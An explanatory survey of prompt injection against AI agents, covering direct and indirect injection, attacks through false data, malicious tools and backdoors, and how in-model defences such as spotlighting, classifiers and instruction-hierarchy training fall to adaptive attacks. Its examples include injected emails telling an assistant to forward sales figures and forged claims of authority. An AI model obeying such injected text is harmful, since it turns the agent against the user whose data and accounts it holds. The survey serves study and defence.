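# The limits of prompt injection defences, and attacks on AI agents that need no injected instruction

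## How an agent reads its prompt, and three routes an attack can take

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of doing what its developer or user asked. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system. An agent repeatedly reads its input, chooses an action and reads the result. Because it can act, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions may send the attacker private files, whereas a chatbot would only produce an odd answer.

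Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022 and have not solved it. In December 2025, two months after launching a browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and compared it to scams and social engineering. Some attacks on agents need no injected instruction. They give the agent false information, or they alter the model or its tools so that nothing suspicious appears in the text. Telling these attacks apart requires knowing fairly exactly what an agent reads.

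### One email assistant, step by step

The software developer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), describes a personal assistant with access to its user's email. The user asks it to find the latest message with a travel itinerary, pull out the flight number and forward it to the user's partner.

Before the user types anything, the developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and defines tools, such as one for searching the mailbox, one for opening a message and one for sending a message. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. *Define tools*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says that Anthropic's software combines these definitions with the developer's text into a single system prompt. A tool description is therefore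 prose that the model reads, and Anthropic calls a detailed one by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs.

When the request arrives, software joins everything into one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a language model operates. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". OpenAI (2025) has published the exact layout for its gpt-oss models. Special marker tokens open and close each message, and a header gives the message a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model writes its answer, the sequence contains, in order, the system message, the developer's instructions and tool definitions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its call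 to the weather tool and the temperature the tool returned. The sequence ends with the opening of a new assistant message, which the model then completes.

The email assistant's first output is a tool call, a search for the itinerary. Ordinary software runs the search and appends the result to the sequence. (Anthropic tells developers to return the result inside a new user message; OpenAI's format gives tool output its own role.) The model then reads the longer sequence and continues it. By default, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model either calls a tool or responds directly on each turn. Here it opens the airline's email, calls the sending tool with the flight number and the partner's address, reads the confirmation and tells the user that it is done. When the model calls the sending tool, the sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the airline's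 email, and the choice of recipient depends on the whole sequence.

*AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, has a compact notation for this:

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent $\mathcal{A}$ produces a tool call $T$ from the system instruction, the user's request, the history of earlier steps and the content $C$ it has retrieved. These four inputs make up the agent's context. "Prompt" in the broad sense means the same thing, although many people use the word only for what a developer or user types.

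The role markers carry an order of priority. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. But the model applies this ranking as part of how it predicts text, and no separate program checks the outcome. Formatting instructions have a similar limit. OpenAI's guide warns that asking for a fixed format in the prompt will influence the model but won't guarantee the format. To guarantee it, the developer must write a formal grammar and enforce it while the model generates, but nobody has such a grammar for the rule "obey only the user".

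### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The name "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that experiments Riley Goodside had posted the day before amounted to a security exploit and needed a name. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text from English into French. The text was itself an order to disregard the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and that the model must not follow them. GPT-3 printed the taunt again, so the most natural defence, adding instructions to the prompt, failed in the first published demonstration.

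In that form the attack is direct, meaning the attacker supplies the user's input. *AgentVisor* writes this input as $I_u \oplus \delta$, the user's request with an adversarial addition. Real cases followed within days. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection to the literature. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves documents, anyone who can write one of those documents can address the model, whereas people had previously assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. They tested this on real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, could read whatever page the user had open in the browser, and it followed instructions on the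 page even when a human reader could not see them. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, send them by email, hide them in a picture, or get users to copy and paste them. In the notation above, the user's request is unchanged and the attacker's addition goes into the retrieved content, $C_t \oplus \delta$.

To attack the email assistant, a stranger therefore needs only the user's address. The stranger emails the user an instruction for the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and forward them. When the user next asks for a summary of the inbox, that message enters the sequence along with the others. Greshake and colleagues also noted that if an assistant can both read and send mail, an injected message could have itself forwarded to other mailboxes and spread like a computer worm.

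A model can follow instructions in retrieved text even when no attacker put them there. In June 2024 Willison reported that somebody had built a demo that answered questions from the documentation of one of his programs. When they asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. Its search had retrieved release notes in which Willison illustrated a feature by quoting a command that told a model to play a gerbil. The model followed the command, although to a human reader it was plainly an example in a manual.

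People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in a story. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The difference matters because a filter trained to recognise jailbreaks may pass a request to forward the sales figures, which is objectionable only because of who wrote it. The two do overlap. Many products put part of their safety rules in the system prompt, where injected text can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat models that developers use to detect injections.

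Sources differ on how "prompt injection" relates to "jailbreaking" and what it covers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish the two terms but allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, written for the general public, uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude direct injection. The disagreement matters little for agents, because their users worry about indirect injection, which every definition includes.

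### Why SQL has a cure and natural language does not

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a familiar way of breaking into websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a site looks up users by name and pastes whatever the visitor types straight into the query. A visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command, and the database will run the rest as code.

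Programmers fixed this with the parameterised query. The program contains the line `select * from users where username = ?` and passes the name separately. The question mark can stand only for a value, so if a visitor types a command, the database searches for a user with that name and finds none. This works because SQL has a strict grammar, so the structure of the query does not depend on the visitor's text.

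Willison first hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model of the day already took an "instruction" and an "input" as separate parameters, and that injections in the input still worked. Separate inputs are of little use if the model doesn't keep their contents apart. Four days after the original post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architecture of current models.

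In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two misleads security engineers into expecting a similar cure. A database handles instructions differently from data, so a defence can enforce the difference, but a language model processes all its input in the same way, by predicting the next token. In one of the post's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that orders approval. The model processes that line in the same way as the recruiter's criteria. David C argues that detecting injections, marking the data as data and training models to prefer real instructions all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

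Bruce Schneier made a related argument in 2024 in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. In the 1960s, blowing a whistle of the right pitch into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls, because the network sent its control signals along the same path as voices. AT&T responded by changing the tones or keeping them secret, but the weakness remained until a redesign in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that language models can separate instructions from data in this way soon, because people want the data to affect what the model does. For example, a user may tell the assistant to read a colleague's email and do what she asks. The assistant then has to take instructions from retrieved content, and a rule against ever acting on data would make it unusable. But it should follow only the colleague's instructions, and only within what the user would have approved.

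David C's claim that a model makes no distinction between data and instruction is too strong if taken literally, because role markers exist and makers train models to respond to them. The argument does support the weaker claim that nothing *enforces* the distinction, at least in models as people now build them. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that marks the distinction inside the model. An ordinary model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by the same rule whether the token comes from an instruction or a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that every token carries a mark of its status from the first layer of the network onward. Models with this change scored better on a measure of how well they separate instructions from data, even without dedicated safety training. The missing distinction is therefore not inevitable. But a model with rotated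 embeddings still computes its next token from instructions and data together, so it lacks the guarantee of a parameterised query, where the database cannot execute a parameter.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges coerces into using its privileges on their behalf. The email assistant fits this description well, because it can open the user's mailbox and send mail from it, and the stranger, who can do neither, uses a message to make the assistant act for them. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that the sensible course is to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and give up on systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The post is slightly inconsistent about how strong this claim is, with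 injection described in some places as something that "may never" be fully mitigated and in another as a risk that can't be. The weaker claim follows from the way models work, but the stronger one would need a proof.

### What an attack needs from the context

Everything so far concerns attacks that inject an instruction. We can sort attacks on agents more broadly by what the attacker has to get into the context, and the email assistant illustrates the possibilities.

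The first route is an injected instruction, as when the stranger's message orders the assistant to forward the sales figures. The second is data without an instruction. Someone forges an email from the airline with the wrong flight number, and the assistant, doing exactly what the user asked, sends that number to the user's partner. In the third, the attacker doesn't need to put anything in the context, so the emails, the request and the system prompt are all in order. Instead, the programmer who supplied the sending tool may have written it to copy every outgoing message to a third party, or someone may have corrupted the model's training data.

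Existing research already makes some of these distinctions. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) lists "misinformation" separately from indirect injection and defines it as false, outdated or unreliable claims "rather than executable instructions". *MemMorph* (2026) covers planted memory records that look like facts and lead the agent to reach the attacker's conclusion by itself. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by their access, including those who can only send prompts, those who control web pages or documents, those who can influence training data, and those who can tamper with software before it reaches the user. This helps identify who might attack, but it groups injected instructions with poisoned documents because the same person can plant either, and judging a defence requires separating the two.

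An ideal inspector who read every word of the context before the model did would notice a command to forward the sales figures, but would miss a wrong flight number unless they rang the airline. Nothing in the context would reveal the tool that copies outgoing mail. Similarly, a model that never acted on orders from anyone but its developer and user would solve prompt injection, but the forged airline email would work as well as before.

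Some attacks are harder to classify. A command hidden in a tool's description is prompt injection, because software copies the description into the prompt and the command reaches the model as text. It can look like an attack through software because the attacker supplies a tool and never writes to the user. OpenAI's format puts tool definitions in the developer's message, which ranks above the user's, so even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would give the command more weight than anything the user says. A tool's supplier can use any of the three routes by putting a command in the description, returning a false value in the result, or including malicious code that the model never sees.

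A false price is the simplest example of a false value. A shopping agent asks a tool what a product costs, the tool returns a figure that is too low, and the agent buys the product. The figure is in the agent's context, but it is not a command. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) treats the manipulation of tool results as separate from direct and indirect injection, but its category also includes hostile text in those results. If a result also contains a command to buy immediately, that command is an injected instruction.

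Backdoors are harder to classify. An attacker tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Sometimes the attacker must also find a way to put the phrase there, perhaps by email. The phrase contains no instruction and would have no effect on any other model. The danger lies in the altered model, so the attack belongs with those that work outside the context, although its trigger appears in the context. Greshake and colleagues saw a resemblance between backdoors and indirect injection, but noted that injection takes much less skill and money and almost no control over the model. Schneier goes further and counts malicious instructions in training data as a form of prompt injection. That makes the term too broad to be useful. The model does not reread its training data when it runs, so a filter on the context cannot remove what it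 learned.

The border between an order and a false statement is also less sharp than the airline example suggests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now look like social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretence. It describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025, which posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. The email asked for certain steps and falsely claimed that the user's assistant had full authority to carry them out. In tests where the user asked for research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. The requests are injected instructions, and the claim of authority is false data that makes the requests more persuasive. OpenAI concludes that, for a filter, recognising such a message becomes the same problem as recognising a lie.

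If "prompt" means everything the model reads, a false price goes through the prompt just as an injected command does. Only an attack that needs nothing in the context avoids the prompt entirely. A backdoor that waits for a phrase still depends on the prompt for its trigger. An attack can also switch routes. *MalTool* (2026) includes tools whose code writes crafted records into an agent's memory. The attack begins in software that the model never reads, and it enters the context as false data the next time the agent looks something up.

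## Defences that rely on the model, and attackers who adapt to them

A developer can leave the agent's powers as they are and try to get a model to notice or ignore injected instructions. The developer might reword the prompt, add a second model that screens what the first one reads, or choose a model trained to resist such instructions. These in-model defences take little work to add, and most of them did very well in their inventors' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, ten of them against prompt injection, with methods adapted to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

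### What each defence changes

Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique, puts delimiters around part of the context so that the model can tell retrieved text from its instructions. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Once the email assistant has opened the airline's message, the software reminds it that the user wants a flight number forwarded. Both techniques rely on injected text drawing the model away from the user's task. If the injected text presents its demand as something the task requires, a reminder of the task does not discredit it. Attackers can also imitate formatting, which weakens delimiters. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested spotlighting on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against five fixed attacks. The share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task fell only from 33% to 29% on average, and it barely changed for the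 attack that mimics a chat's own markers.

An injection classifier is a separate, usually small, model that reads incoming text and withholds anything it flags as unsafe. Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI all work this way. A classifier can succeed only if injections look different from ordinary text, but an injected request to forward the sales figures looks like ordinary office mail. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections showed no clear intention to override the user, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages.

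Data Sentinel and MELON look for signs that incoming text has already taken control of a model. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably changed what the model is doing. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused it. Both checks depend on the attacker not anticipating them.

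The instruction hierarchy trains a model to follow OpenAI's ranking of message roles, so that it weighs a command by the channel it came through, however authoritative the wording. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which existing attacks, without any adaptation, scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against the hierarchy in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b is also trained to follow the hierarchy. When He and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks on it, the model carried out the attacker's task in 37 of 40 cases.

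Other fine-tuning methods give the model practice on injections. StruQ, short for "structured queries", starts from a record of what the model did when nobody had tampered with its data. The trainers then insert an injection and adjust the model until it does the same thing anyway. He and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)\right]$$

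Here $H'_t$ is the context at step $t$ containing the injection, $a_t$ is the action from the clean record, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that action. The loss is small when the model behaves as though the injection were absent. SecAlign instead uses two responses to the same tampered context and trains the model to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that obeys the attacker. Meta SecAlign is a later version with open weights. All these methods train on injections built from templates or by hand, and rely on the resistance carrying over to attacks that were not in the training data.

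### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A static test replays attacks written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and revises each attempt after seeing the result of the last. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that cryptographers should assume their opponent knows the system, and they have done so since. Nasr and colleagues complain that research on language models had dropped this assumption and was testing defences with old lists of attacks, or with generic attack software run on a small budget.

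They used four kinds of attacker:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to find text that pushes it towards a chosen output
- a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for text that got past the defence
- an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote promising attempts and another scored them, for up to 800 queries per case
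- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes

No defence was tested against all four attack methods. The gradient method was used only in a jailbreak test, so the evidence on prompt injection comes from reinforcement learning, search and human attackers.

The two jailbreak defences should be considered separately, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user. RPO, which optimises the wording of a protective prompt, failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of gradient attacks. Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed every time. These results support the general criticism of static testing, but they have little bearing on an agent that reads a stranger's email.

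Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the ten injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs an everyday office or travel task with an attacker's task hidden in the data. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the researchers' search raised the rate above 95% for both. Against Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Against MELON, it succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew the design. The researchers used simpler tests without tools for StruQ and Data Sentinel, and reinforcement learning got past both in every case.

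The results vary more by model than those headline figures suggest. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of AgentDojo cases in which a fixed attack worked, and the second is the share that the search broke within its 800 queries. Both figures are from Nasr and colleagues.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
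| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

The well-known 1% figure matches the result for spotlighting paired with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. On Gemini, spotlighting gave almost no protection, even against the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, it cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would break this model too. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

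The two numbers in each cell differ in how success was counted as well as in adaptation. The first comes from one fixed template, while the second counts a case as broken if any of up to 800 tries worked. Most successful attacks needed far fewer tries, however. On Gemini, the median was 13 queries with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

The human results use a different unit from those above, the share of submissions that succeeded. Most submissions failed. Against spotlighting, 43.7% succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fewer than 1% on GPT-5 Mini. But an attacker needs only one success. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person broke each one, while the search broke 69%. The best single participant who tried all 29 broke 75%. The competition did not tell entrants which defence they faced or whether there was one.

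### What fixed tests leave out

A static test would be less misleading if its attacks resembled those of a determined attacker. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, checked for this resemblance by building PIAtlas, which classifies injections by how their text influences the model. Its six classes cover injections that manipulate the instruction itself, imitate a trusted source, disguise their wording, give a social reason to comply, invent a scenario in which compliance seems proper, or dictate the form of the reply. An injection often belongs to several classes.

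Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and used a language model to sort 8,663 of them into six classes. The first author labelled a sample of 300 without seeing the model's answers and largely agreed with them. Four common benchmarks for agent defences, including AgentDojo, cover only two to four of the six classes, so a good score on one of them doesn't show how well a defence handles the classes that benchmark omits.

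They then compared 4,663 templates, mostly from benchmarks, with 4,000 from a public competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Disguised wording appeared in 5% of the first set and 69% of the second. Imitation of a trusted source rose from 35% to 76%, and social reasons to comply from 29% to 67%, while invented scenarios fell from 14% to 4%. The competition figures show what people tried against a defence, not necessarily what worked, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions reached their goal. The figures also cover only one kind of assistant. Even so, a defence tested on almost no disguised text would have had to handle it in most of these attacks.

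Training has the same problem because it uses whatever attacks the trainers collect. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two automated tools that generate injections for training. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new cases with three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's task in 19 cases, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's did so in 11.

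This result compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training on attacks made either one worse than an untrained agent, though reports of it can give that impression. The comparison is also small. The agent trained on the larger collection was weaker in three of four settings, but in two of those three the gap was one or two cases out of 40, and in the fourth setting it did better by one case. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the 40 cases were known weak spots, where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model.

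He and colleagues offer an explanation that is more persuasive than the count. Both tools get a reward for each success, so once they find a trick that works, they keep using it. Both also have a mechanism to force variety, but it measures differences in wording, so the tools can satisfy it by rephrasing the same trick. He and colleagues built a third tool that earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new strategy. It collected more attacks than either of the other two, and the agents trained on this larger but more varied set were still the most robust in all four settings.

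Their complete system, PIPETTE, adds training in which the agent checks whether each planned action serves the user's request. Under two automated searches of about 250 attempts per case, the attack success rate on three models was between 0% and 10%. This is still a mild test by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, whose search ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacking model in the PIPETTE tests was small and used stock prompts that didn't mention PIPETTE. The strength of the search can matter a great deal. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded in 12.5% of cases against the 8-billion-parameter version in the PIPETTE tests, and in 96% against the 70-billion-parameter version under the stronger search. Model size and test cases also differed, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

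### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A stranger who can send one email can send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a well-documented example. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same figures to coding tests. Anthropic lists a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use separately from its coding tests in the system card, the document that reports a model's safety evaluations.) With $p = 0.047$, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure, and 99%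 after a hundred, which is far too high.

So the attempts were not independent draws with the same odds. A simple model that fits well is that 37% of the test cases never give way to these attacks, and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds about 7.5% of the time. That gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly the reported figures. But three figures are too few to prove the model right. The resistant cases might give way after many more attempts, perhaps five hundred, or the attacks may have been so alike that a case which withstood one also withstood similar ones. PIPETTE's findings about repeated tricks make the second explanation plausible. If it is correct, an attacker who tried new kinds of attack would succeed more often than the model predicts.

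The success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to risk. Extrapolating from it overestimates how many cases will eventually see a successful attack, but quoting it alone leaves out that attacks eventually succeeded in well over half of them. The average success rate also matters less to attackers than to testers, because attackers can concentrate on tasks where the agent is weak. Attackers' main handicap is that they may never see how the agent responded if they send injections by email, whereas the searches in these studies received feedback after every attempt.

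How often repeated attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### Scores of current models

The figures for Opus 4.5 are out of date. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in spring 2026 attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and that the rate stayed near zero when attackers had a hundred attempts. Claude models were by then close to the best possible score on that benchmark, and TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced it with one developed together with Gray Swan and the British and American government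 institutes that test AI. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen for their broad effectiveness. On it, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with a single attempt and 5.5% of the time within fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted.

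This is clear progress, and a developer choosing a model should take it into account. But the new benchmark draws on a prepared list of attacks, so it is closer to a static test than to the search that Nasr and colleagues ran. If its 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, zero failures would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. That bound applies only to attacks of the same kind. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which 720 runs produced no successful injection, and a later targeted attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger that gave the model no harmful order and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. If the 720 runs were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.4%, but that bound would not cover an attack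 from outside the pool tested.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation reported. It also records a regression, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises as greater weakness to instructions in text that users paste in themselves. This case is hard for the instruction hierarchy because pasted text arrives in the user's own message and so carries the user's authority, and the model has to infer from the wording that someone else wrote it. Cheaper models also appear to have improved, judging by Pogorelec's article on Claude Haiku 5.5, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

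Comparing companies is harder. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the benchmark where Opus 4.5 reached 63%, but both companies have since replaced those models. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures at the time of Opus 4.6 and found that only Anthropic published injection success rates in this much detail. Outside testing may fill part of the gap. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and both government institutes, drew on a large public competition in indirect injection.

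### One layer, and what the laboratories concede

These scores are compatible with the warnings from OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that injection may never be fully solved, because a low measured rate does not guarantee safety. Damianakis and Psounis go further than those warnings and describe a broad agreement in the field that injection is "not solvable, only containable". Narisetty and colleagues rightly limit their claim to the lack of a guarantee. They argue that because the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data, no amount of training or filtering can ensure that it will refuse. They explicitly do not claim that these defences always fail, and they see value in them as one layer among several.

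The main argument for such a layer is that it makes attacks take more effort. Many attackers are opportunists who copy a known injection, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some of them. PIGuard raised the number of attempts a skilled attacker needed against Gemini from 13 to 46, which also gives somebody more chances to notice the attack. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the model alone and 2.09% with the company's additional safeguards, so the safeguards stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would have got through. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes a stronger claim by Cherny about Opus 5, that model training, injection detectors and an automatic check on actions together reduce the success rate to roughly zero.

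An extra layer of defence adds more protection if it fails on different attacks from the other layers. If a model obeys 5% of injections and a filter misses 10%, the two together let through 0.5%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both, so multiplying the rates is no longer justified. Nasr and colleagues still succeeded against several detectors combined. In the graphical-interface tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. The benefit was smaller than in the Opus 4.8 tests, which used a different model and setting, but this is what one would expect if the layers share weaknesses and the attacker has time to find them.

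## How the model represents who is speaking

Most in-model defences need the model to treat a sentence in an email differently from the same sentence typed by the user. Since the words are identical, the difference has to come from the role tag (the marker tokens and header that show which role a message belongs to). Whether these defences can work depends partly on how the model uses that tag.

### How a role tag gets its meaning

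According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), role tags began as a formatting trick. Early language models only continued text, so they might follow a question with another question. Users found that an answer became the most likely continuation if they labelled the lines of a prompt as coming from a user and an assistant. Developers later replaced these labels with special tokens inserted by software. They added roles as needed, including one for tool output and one for the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The tags also gradually came to mark how much authority a message has.

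A model learns what a new marker token means when developers fine-tune it on conversations formatted with these tags, in which the desired responses carry out the user's requests and treat tool output as information. But this training rewards the right output regardless of which features of the input the model used to produce it. Text inside user tags nearly always reads like a request, and text inside reasoning tags reads like someone thinking aloud. The model can therefore learn to respond to the style of a message as well as its tag, and training on ordinary conversations does little to make it rely on the tag over the style.

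Modern processors can enforce an access rule on memory. As Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, software can mark a region as not executable, and the processor then won't run anything stored there, even a valid program. No such mechanism enforces a role tag, which affects the output only as far as the model has learned to use it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned models to distinguish system text from user text and found that they often relied on the type of task in a passage, or on how close the passage was to the beginning of the text. Adding training examples weakened these shortcuts, but mostly patched them one at a time. It helped more to change the position numbers that the model receives with each token, so that the boundary between roles was easier to detect.

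### Reading a role from the model's internal states

When a model obeys a command in an email, it may have represented the email as if the user had written it, or it may have represented it correctly as tool output and followed the command anyway. The model's behaviour alone doesn't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish the two cases by looking inside the model. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from those numbers.

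A probe trained on ordinary conversations would be useless here, because it could learn to recognise the style of each role and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text that were not conversations and put each one inside five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could only learn what the tag did to the hidden states. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$, the probe gives a probability for each role $r$:

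$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t})$$

The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. With all the tags removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

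A larger test, closer to an attack on an agent, gave a similar result. Ye and colleagues put messages that people had written to chatbots inside tool tags. In four open models, these messages still had average user scores between 76% and 88%, and their tool scores never exceeded 20%. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for this effect, in which text that sounds like one role produces internal states like those of that role, whatever its tag. Position also affects the scores. When they placed a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a text, its system score in gpt-oss-20b was only 5%, whereas untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%.

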